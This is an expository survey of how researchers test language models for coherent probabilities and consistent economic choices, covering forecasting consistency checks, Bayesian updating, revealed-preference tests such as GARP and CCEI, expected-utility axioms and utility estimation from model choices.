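Coherence is especially useful for judging forecasts about distant events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks on linked questions and tested eight models, most with more than one style of prompt. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all had been settled by September 2024, so the researchers could compare coherence with accuracy.

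Their score is also a guaranteed profit, but from a market in which prices respond to trades. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

*V* = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

For the rain example, *V* is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so they also miss 1 by 0.1 and *L* is again 0.05, but *V* is about 0.057. The logarithm makes *V* larger for the second pair because moving a probability from 1% to 11% multiplies it by eleven. This difference matters to anyone who relies on forecasts of rare events.

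The table shows five of the checks. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns show the correlation across forecasters between incoherence and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

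| Check | What should hold | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | *P*(*A* and *B*) within the limits set by *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
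| Expected evidence | *P*(*A*) = average of *P*(*A* given *B*) and *P*(*A* given not *B*), weighted by how likely *B* is | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Across all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional check was the most informative on the first set, while the negation check's correlation was positive on one set and negative on the other. Better models may just be both more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, so coherence adds some information beyond that test, but perhaps not much. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

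o1-mini failed almost as often when the question was merely reworded (the paraphrase row) as when it was negated. Much of its apparent incoherence may therefore be ordinary variation between answers, which averaging over several runs would reduce.

### Noise and lasting contradictions

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. The test uses the law of total probability, the rule in the table's last row. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model can judge how careful each source is from its record. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. The probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, the probability of closure is 0.114, and if it is careless, 0.374. These fit together:

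0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The residual *r* is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer implied by its other probabilities. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. With σ² as the variance of *r* across the three wordings of a question, the lasting part of the incoherence is

√(average of *r̄*² − σ²/3)

where *r̄* is a question's average residual over its three wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains in an average of three.

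Potash tested seven current models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average residuals of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26, but the part that persists across repeated answers was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would make GLM's probabilities much more coherent, while Gemini's would remain incoherent. The estimates of the persistent part come from only 57 items, so their intervals are wide, and GLM's includes zero.

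Every model was almost perfectly coherent on the simpler items that stated all the numbers and required only calculation. Residuals were largest when a claim combined several facts and the prompt described the sources in words such as "usually". Claude Haiku 5.5's residual averaged 0.80 on those items, equivalent to answering 50% when asked directly while its other answers implied 31% or 69%. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, yet DeepSeek was less coherent on average. A model's answers were also no more coherent when the wording of a question led it to reason for longer.

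Larger residuals were correlated with larger errors in every model, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this relation is unavoidable, because if two routes to the same probability give answers 0.5 apart in log-odds, at least one must be 0.25 or more from the truth. The residual cannot show which one. When the two answers clearly disagreed, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the answer from the other route was usually worse for Haiku.

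### Rare conjunction errors, frequent reversals

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether a student will pass an exam. The score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100. It was positive for 14 models, including GPT-5.4 (+10.0), and negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When the scenario stated the probability, every model scored zero. A pull toward 50% can't explain the nonzero scores, because the two percentages would still add up to 100.

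The score measures how far a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100%. It doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive score as optimism, because a model scores +10 whether it gives 60% for success and 50% for failure or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because it rated both outcomes as more likely than not, at about 57% and 56%.

They also ran two other tests on five models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The first checked whether a model rated two things both happening as more probable than one of them alone. GPT-3 had made this error in the problem about Linda the bank teller, but the five models made it in only 0–10% of cases.

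The second test adds evidence step by step and checks whether the probability moves in the right direction. For example, a job applicant's chances should rise with each extra year of relevant experience. In English, the models reversed the expected order in 28–33% of comparisons. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training teaches models to follow a single-step rule more easily than to judge consistently over a series of steps.

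A reversal is not incoherent. Probability theory allows an applicant with three years of experience to have worse chances than one with two, so that answer does not expose the model to a Dutch book. The reversal is an error only if the added evidence favors the outcome, which depends on how well the researchers wrote the item. If an extra year barely changes the estimate, random variation can also reverse the order.

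### Updating on evidence

Coherence also limits how beliefs change. Bayes' rule says that after seeing evidence *c*, the probability of a hypothesis θ should be proportional to how likely θ was beforehand times how well it predicted *c*:

*P*(θ | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | θ) × *P*(θ)

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and five co-authors, 2025) uses flight recommendations to test how models update on new evidence. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user weighs these features the same way every time, so the model should work out the weights from the user's choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often used simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants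 the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained one version of a model to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant starts out knowing nothing about the user. They trained another version on the user's true choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On new examples, the version trained to copy the ideal assistant matched it in 84% of cases and the version trained on true choices in 69%, while the original model was near the chance rate of one in three.

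This measure favors the version that trained on the assistant's recommendations, but the two versions also made different errors. When that version was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% when the other version was wrong. Its uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30. This may be because a user's true choice in the first round depends on preferences no one could know yet. Training on that choice rewards lucky guesses, while the assistant's recommendation reflects only the evidence so far.

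Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal state. The version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations had beliefs closer to the ideal assistant's. Transferring these beliefs into the other version improved its recommendations, but not to the first version's level, so the two versions also differed in how they used their beliefs.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on tables of past cases. Each case has up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model must estimate the probability of the outcome in a new case. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors with zero or one feature when they reasoned before answering. Errors in belief appeared with three features and grew with five.

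Some of these errors may come from the benchmark's definition of the right answer. The outcome depended only on how many features were present, which the prompt did not mention. When Sun and colleagues let the correct probability depend on which features were present, the measured errors shrank. (Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states is a separate question.)

Researchers can also check a model's updating against its own predictions. If a person expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, they should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, which becomes 0.8 after it writes A and 0.3 after it writes something else. The average later probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the starting probability. If the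 two later values were 0.9 and 0.4, the average would be 0.7 and the belief would drift.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The instruction to keep answering may have caused some of the drift, because it changed the answers. On common-sense questions, accuracy was 78% when the model answered once and 50% when it wrote a series. Starting the series with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78% and reduced the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift further.

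### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but incoherent

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Checking this requires knowing whether the events happened. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town, and a model always gives rain a probability of 90% and no rain 10%. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but they are badly calibrated because it rains only 50% of the time.

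A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose that half the days are cloudy and half are clear, and that it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 40% of clear ones. The model assigns rain a probability of 0.6 on cloudy days and 0.4 on clear days, but when asked for the probability of no rain, it always gives 0.5. These probabilities are all calibrated, including the last, since half of all days are dry. But on every cloudy day the model gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the same pair that let the bettor win money from it.

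Making probabilities coherent can improve them, but often only slightly. For example, changing a model's forecasts from 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers their total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The total falls either way, but the reduction is tiny compared with the error that remains, and one of the two forecasts can still get worse, as the forecast for rain does if it rains.

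Paleka and colleagues tried such a correction on GPT-4o mini. It made the forecasts more coherent on the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably make them more coherent on other checks or more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The same forecaster would fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, so a test should combine several checks.

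In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models more coherent by training them further on automatically generated texts. Training for coherence has had mixed effects on calibration, which Kim and colleagues measured as the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On science exam questions, this gap was 0.125 when Llama answered directly. After training against drift, it was 0.085 with five independent answers in the prompt but 0.194 with one.

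Training for accuracy may be the better way to make a model's probabilities coherent. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the reward did not include consistency. This agrees with probability theory, in which probabilities that match the true ones must be coherent, even though coherent probabilities can be far from the truth.

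## Are a model's choices consistent with any goal?

Choices can contradict one another, just as probabilities can. Economists can test for this without knowing what the chooser wants. They use revealed preference, the idea that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another prefers the first. With enough purchases, an analyst can check whether any goal would explain them all. A "goal" here means a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

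### A contradiction in two purchases

A model buys apples and pears on two days. The first number in each pair below refers to apples and the second to pears.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On the first day, the model chose (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) and still had money for more fruit, so it must prefer (2, 4). On the second day, it chose (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) and had money left over, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function fits both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

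In general, let *x*ₜ be the bundle bought at prices *p*ₜ. Then *x*ₜ ranks at least as high as *x*ₛ if *x*ₛ would have cost no more at those prices (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ), and strictly higher if *x*ₛ would have cost less. Rankings carry over along chains, so if *x*₁ ranks above *x*₂ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, then *x*₁ ranks above *x*₃. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) states that if *x*ₜ ranks at least as high as *x*ₛ, directly or through a chain, then *x*ₛ may not directly rank strictly above *x*ₜ.

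In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ > 0 such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one.

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of a bundle, and λₜ is the value of one more unit of money at the time of purchase. In the example, the second condition requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. If a model's choices pass, then by the theorem at least one goal fits them, though usually many do.

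### The size of the contradiction

GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually report the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which measures how badly it fails. They compare bundles after shrinking every budget by a factor *e*, so *x*ₜ ranks above *x*ₛ only if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *e* × *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, *e* = 0.8 shrinks each budget from 10 to 8. The other bundle costs exactly 8, so it no longer costs less than the budget, and the CCEI is 0.8.

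The index can miss a violation when two costs are exactly equal. If the model had bought (4, 3) on the second day, that bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first day's prices. The two purchases would still violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount would remove the conflict, so the CCEI would be 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, as long as the model always spends its whole budget.

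A trader could exploit the original two purchases. Suppose the model holds (4, 2) and some cash while prices are (1, 2). Its fruit is worth 8 and the (2, 4) it prefers costs 10, so it trades in the fruit and pays 2 in cash. When prices change to (2, 1), its new bundle is also worth 8, and it pays another 2 to swap back. It now has its original fruit and 4 less in cash, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities in a similar way. The loss of 4 on purchases totaling 20 gives a money pump index of 0.2. Such indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but as Andrews points out, they can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

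### GPT-3.5's budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and also tested 347 people.

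The table gives the average CCEI.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four areas and had no violations in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs. Raising the temperature or telling the model to act as, say, an elderly or a female decision maker made no difference.

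Rewording the prices lowered the model's consistency scores. The standard prompt stated how many units of a good one point would buy, and the reworded prompt stated how many points one unit cost. The budgets were identical, so a model with a stable goal would have made the same purchases. People's scores also fell, but by less.

The model's purchases suggest that it misread the prices. With the standard wording, it nearly always bought less of a good as its relative price rose (a correlation of −0.95 or stronger). With the new wording, the correlation was close to zero for risk and time and +0.27 for sharing, so in the sharing task it tended to buy more of the more expensive good. A larger number means a better deal in the standard prompt but a worse deal in the reworded one, so a model that treated the larger number as the better deal both times would make this mistake. Chen and colleagues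 instead suggest that the model relied on phrases common in its training data, such as an equal split. But an equal split alone can't explain the low scores, because a model that always divided its points equally would satisfy GARP.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues tested later, averaged 1.000 on choices about risk.

### What a high score rules out

A test with few budgets is easy to pass. In the fruit example, a model could pick a random point on each of the two budget lines. On the first day it can buy anything from 0 to 10 apples and spend the rest on pears. That purchase would have been cheaper at the second day's prices only if it includes fewer than 3⅓ apples, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, the second day's purchase would have been cheaper at the first day's prices only if it includes fewer than 3⅓ pears. A contradiction needs both, so its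 probability is 1/9, and a random chooser passes 89% of the time. If one budget is so much larger that the two lines never cross, no pair of purchases that uses up both budgets can violate GARP.

With 25 budgets, 300 pairs of choices could conflict. Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked random points on the budget lines GPT-3.5 faced, and 99.9% of these choosers violated GARP. Economists use this comparison to measure a test's power, its ability to detect inconsistent choices. A CCEI of 0.9 is impressive if random choosers score 0.6 on the same budgets, but not if they score 0.88.

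However, a model can pass the test without a considered goal by following a simple rule. A model that always spends half its points on each good passes perfectly, because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. So does one that spends everything on the first good listed, provided the same good always comes first. GPT-3.5 seems to have done more than split its points equally. The preferences Chen and colleagues estimated imply that if one good cost half as much as the other, the model would spend about twice as much on it.

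A test with only two goods also limits which contradictions can be found. With two goods, any cycle of preferences includes a pair of purchases that conflict. With three or more, a model might rank A over B, B over C and C over A even though no two purchases conflict. Andrews therefore expects GARP tests to be more demanding in richer settings, where data are much easier to collect from models than from people.

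### Assigned roles

Choices that follow any stable goal satisfy GARP, so giving a model an unusual role shouldn't lower its CCEI if the model sticks to the role. But *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reported a large drop. The study used standing instructions to assign a role to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and gave it budget tasks modeled on those of Chen and colleagues. The model's average CCEI was 0.916 in a basic role, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert.

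Wen attributes the low consistency to specialists pursuing the aims of their field, such as safety, at the expense of economic rationality. But a buyer who cares only about safety can still be consistent. A CCEI of 0.127 requires choices such as spending the whole budget on one good when it costs about eight times as much as the other, and spending it all on the other good when the prices are reversed. Confusion about the prices, or an error in recording the answers, seems a more likely cause than specialist values.

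Wen's results table lists an average of 0.873 for the GPT model that Chen and colleagues tested, whereas Chen and colleagues' standard averages were all at least 0.997. A second set of runs in the basic role scored 0.850. Wang and colleagues found that personas had no effect on the CCEI. The effect of professional roles therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Moral questions with prices

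*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) extended the method to moral judgments. In October 2024, 39 models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of the statements were that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly.

Seror created budgets by restricting which combinations of ratings a model could choose. In one round, for example, the five ratings might have to add up to 12, with the first counted twice. Raising agreement with the first statement by one point then meant lowering agreement with the others by two points in total. Some rounds counted certain ratings down from 5 instead of up from 0, so that disagreement also used up part of the budget. In each of the 160 rounds, the model picked from a list of 100 allowed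 combinations.

Because the lists were random samples, they might not include the answer a consistent model would choose, and some violations of GARP were probably unavoidable. Seror therefore compared each model's score with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked randomly from the same lists. This comparison also helps detect models that always answer "Option 1", because the content of that option was random.

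Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random choosers. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have done this well. The models as a group were therefore more consistent than chance, but one or two of the seven may not have been. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The models still violated GARP, so no single utility function explains all their answers.

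Seror cautions that a model that answers consistently may only be imitating moral language in its training data, and that the study did not test whether a model's advice or actions match its ratings.

### The four axioms of expected utility

Choices between gambles have to meet further conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser acts as if maximizing expected utility, Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ), exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. For any gambles *L*, *M* and *N*:

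- Completeness: the chooser prefers *L*, prefers *M* or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*.
- Continuity: if *L* is better than *M* and *M* is better than *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- Independence: mixing *L* and *M* with the same *N*, in the same proportions, does not change which one the chooser prefers.

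People often violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice only divides both probabilities in the first by four, so under independence the preference should not have changed.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded a violation if the model refused to compare the options or changed its choice, so position bias counts as incompleteness. For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death.

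The continuity test offers a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, and raises the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model switches to the gamble once and doesn't switch back. In one independence test, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

Models that could think before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that couldn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that can't think first often fail even basic requirements of rationality and are unsuitable for economic decisions.

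Part of this improvement may come from better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, which gave the model a goal from which it could calculate the answers. The independence example is also much easier than Kahneman and Tversky's, since one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens.

Other evidence suggests that models can choose consistently without thinking before they answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by average return and risk, and for most of the tests the researchers averaged out the effect of each portfolio's position in the prompt. The models scored perfectly on preferring portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and their transitivity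 scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. These choices were simpler than the ones in Tak and colleagues' study, and correcting for position removed a source of inconsistency that counted against models in that study.

The twelve models did much worse when a third, clearly inferior portfolio was added. The extra option should not affect the choice between the original two, but it changed the odds between them. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models mostly kept the same order of preference but changed how strongly they preferred one option to the other, so the effect matters mainly when two options are almost equally attractive. A seller whose product is nearly tied with a competitor's might gain from listing a poor third product beside them.

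### A model that follows expected value, mostly

Tak and colleagues studied one small thinking model, Qwen3-4B, in more depth. When it chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, it switched to the gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the guaranteed amount, though the prompts for these choices did not tell it to maximize money. Unlike most people, it gave losses about the same weight as gains. Steering the model by telling it to act afraid made it refuse nearly every gamble.

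Qwen3-4B's prices for ordinary goods were less consistent. People usually want more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, but the model gave lower prices as a seller than as a buyer. This allows a simple money pump. If the model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a trader could buy the mug, sell it back and keep $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to offer a fair price instead of bargaining for a better one.

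Qwen3-4B also avoided unknown odds. One question offered $30 for drawing a red ball from a choice of two urns. The first held 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the second held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the first urn, and most of the other models tested chose it almost every time, far more often than people typically do. A version of Olmo 3 without thinking appeared to be an exception, because it mostly followed the order of the options.

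### Questions with an answer key

Another approach is to write questions about rational choice that have correct answers and grade the model's responses. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic and transitivity to avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy and finding the best response to an opponent. They wrote templates for 49 of the elements and had GPT-4 Turbo generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions from them. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and accepted 98.5% of those they checked.

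STEER gives each question a grade level, as in school, and a subject such as finance or medicine. It summarizes the results in a report card, and users choose what earns credit: correct answers if they want a reliable adviser, or human errors if they want to simulate people. STEER also records which elements depend on simpler ones. A model that finds the best move in a game but fails on transitivity may have learned the format of game questions without the underlying skill.

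In *STEER*, Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, all now several generations old. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, although it may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Its answers were excellent up to grade 5 but no better than guessing from grade 9, where questions about best responses begin. Asking models to explain their reasoning generally helped. *STEER-ME* (2025) is a counterpart to *STEER* for microeconomic reasoning.

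The benchmark measures whether a model can recognize a rational choice when a question has one. A model could score perfectly and still make inconsistent purchases on a user's behalf, violating the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

### Evaluation without labels

Afriat's theorem, a representation theorem, proves that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective explains them. Under Andrews's proposal, an evaluator can therefore generate budgets, record the model's purchases and calculate 1 − CCEI without human ratings or correct answers. The same number can serve as a penalty in training.

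Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they fail to maximize a utility function. A benchmark that tests only a few chosen properties, by contrast, may miss other kinds of contradiction.

A model can have coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases but still not combine the two properly. Andrews therefore adds a third test, based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model buys claims that each pay 1 in one state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. For example, it might buy 3 rain claims and 7 dry claims when each claim costs 1, then 4 rain claims and 2 dry claims when the price of rain claims doubles. Both purchases cost 10, and they satisfy GARP because the first bundle would have cost 13 at the new prices, so the model could no longer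 afford it.

No single belief about rain explains both purchases if extra money becomes less valuable as the model has more of it. If *q* is the probability of rain and *u*′ is the value of one more unit of money, expected utility requires

*q* *u*′(rain payoff) / [(1 − *q*) *u*′(dry payoff)] = price of a rain claim / price of a dry claim

At the first prices, both sides equal 1. At the second prices, the right side is 2, but the left side is at most 1 because the rain payoff has risen from 3 to 4 and the dry payoff has fallen from 7 to 2.

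According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run this test on a language model. One reason to expect violations is that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions in work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), which Andrews cites.

Andrews proposes counting a contradiction against the model even if it arises only because the evaluator reworded the problem. By that rule, GPT-3.5's purchases under the two descriptions of prices should be tested together.

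Andrews acknowledges limits to the proposal. A model can pass every test with arbitrary beliefs and aims, so the penalties can only supplement other evaluations. The result also depends on which axioms the evaluator chooses, and the joint test of beliefs and preferences covers only monetary payoffs. A further problem is that a model trained on the penalty alone could bring 1 − CCEI to zero by always splitting its budget equally, whatever the user needed.

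### Whether coherence is the right standard

The main practical argument for coherence is that contradictory choices cost money. A model that buys for a customer and can be led through a cycle of trades will lose the customer's money, whatever the customer wants. The argument is weaker for a model that only gives advice, or for one that keeps a record of earlier trades and stops when it is paying to return to where it began.

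Avoiding unknown odds is the clearest case where violating expected utility may be reasonable. A model that chooses the urn with 25 red balls when red wins may believe that the other urn holds fewer, which is consistent with expected utility. It contradicts expected utility if it also chooses the known urn when black wins, because it would then have to give both red and black a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, although one of them must be drawn. In the questions that Tak and colleagues describe, red always wins, so the model's choices show caution about unknown odds but no violation.

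Even a model that avoided the unknown urn for both colors would be following a rule that many economists defend. It could consider every probability of red from 30% to 70% and judge each bet by its worst case. The $30 bet is then worth 0.3 × 30 = $9 on either color from the unknown urn, compared with $15 from the known one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989, and Andrews notes that later work provides tests for such rules on limited data. Some would consider this caution a virtue in a system that faces real uncertainty, such as one choosing a drug with little trial data, but an evaluator who penalized every departure from expected utility would train the model not to show it.

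A similar objection applies to completeness. Tak and colleagues count a model as violating this axiom if it calls two options incomparable. But if a user asks whether to care for a sick parent or accept a job abroad, declining to rank the two may be better than giving a consistent answer. Andrews also cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who question whether theories of rational choice are a suitable foundation for the behavior of language models.

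Coherence also doesn't show that a goal is good. A shopping assistant that always spends the whole budget on products from the company that built it has a CCEI of 1. An assistant that tries to follow its customer's wishes but sometimes misreads a price will score lower, but most customers would still be better off with it.

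## Fitting preferences and values to a model's choices

Tests such as GARP show whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Researchers can also estimate such a function to measure, for example, how strongly a model avoids risk or how it ranks a gift of money against a fall in global poverty.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the estimate has to work with probabilities. A random-utility model assumes that each option has a fixed utility *V* plus a random disturbance that changes from one choice to the next, and that the chooser takes the option with the higher total. With the most common type of disturbance,

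*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

If the two utilities are equal, the model chooses A half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Given many choices, the researcher finds the utilities that make them most probable.

Suppose a model chooses a car over a boat in 73% of runs, and a boat over a bicycle in 73%. Both utility gaps are 1, so the gap between the car and the bicycle should be 2, and the model should choose the car 88% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, no three utilities fit all the choices well. Researchers therefore check a fit by using it to predict choices left out of the estimation.

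In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's rule for drawing its next token is a random-utility model. The scores for the possible tokens act as the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the disturbances. A researcher can read the utility gap between the answers "A" and "B" directly from an open model's scores, but has to estimate it from repeated answers if the model is closed. Even a nonsensical prompt produces scores, so the proof doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. Only experiments can show whether the same utilities explain the answers to different prompts.

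### Loss aversion from accepted and rejected gambles

Suppose a researcher offers a model a series of coin flips, each with a gain *G* on heads and a loss *L* on tails, and records whether the model accepts. The best-fitting equation turns out to be

log-odds of accepting = 0.1 × *G* − 0.2 × *L*

The loss-aversion ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so a dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained.

| Gain | Loss | Log-odds | Probability of accepting |
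|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 0 | 50% |
| $30 | $10 | 1 | 73% |
| $20 | $20 | −2 | 12% |

The size of the coefficients measures how decisive the model is. If they were 1 and −2, the ratio would still be 2, but the model would accept the second gamble more than 99.9% of the time.

The gains and losses have to vary independently. If every gain were three times the loss, coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05, which imply no loss aversion, would fit the same choices equally well. The gambles also have to include some where the choice is close. A model that always accepts a $30 gain against a $10 loss, and always refuses a $10 gain against a $10 loss, could have any loss-aversion ratio between 1 and 3. Some models also tend to answer "accept" whatever the gamble, so the equation needs a constant term to account for that tendency.

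### Risk, patience, fairness and trust

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted utility functions from economics to models' choices about dividing money, gambling and waiting for a reward. The models behaved neither like people nor like perfectly rational agents, and most were inconsistent across settings.

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, used classic games to measure chatbots' fairness, trust and cooperation. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. GPT-4's choices fell within the human range, but often at the more generous and cooperative end. Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots acted as if maximizing the average of their own payoff and their partner's.

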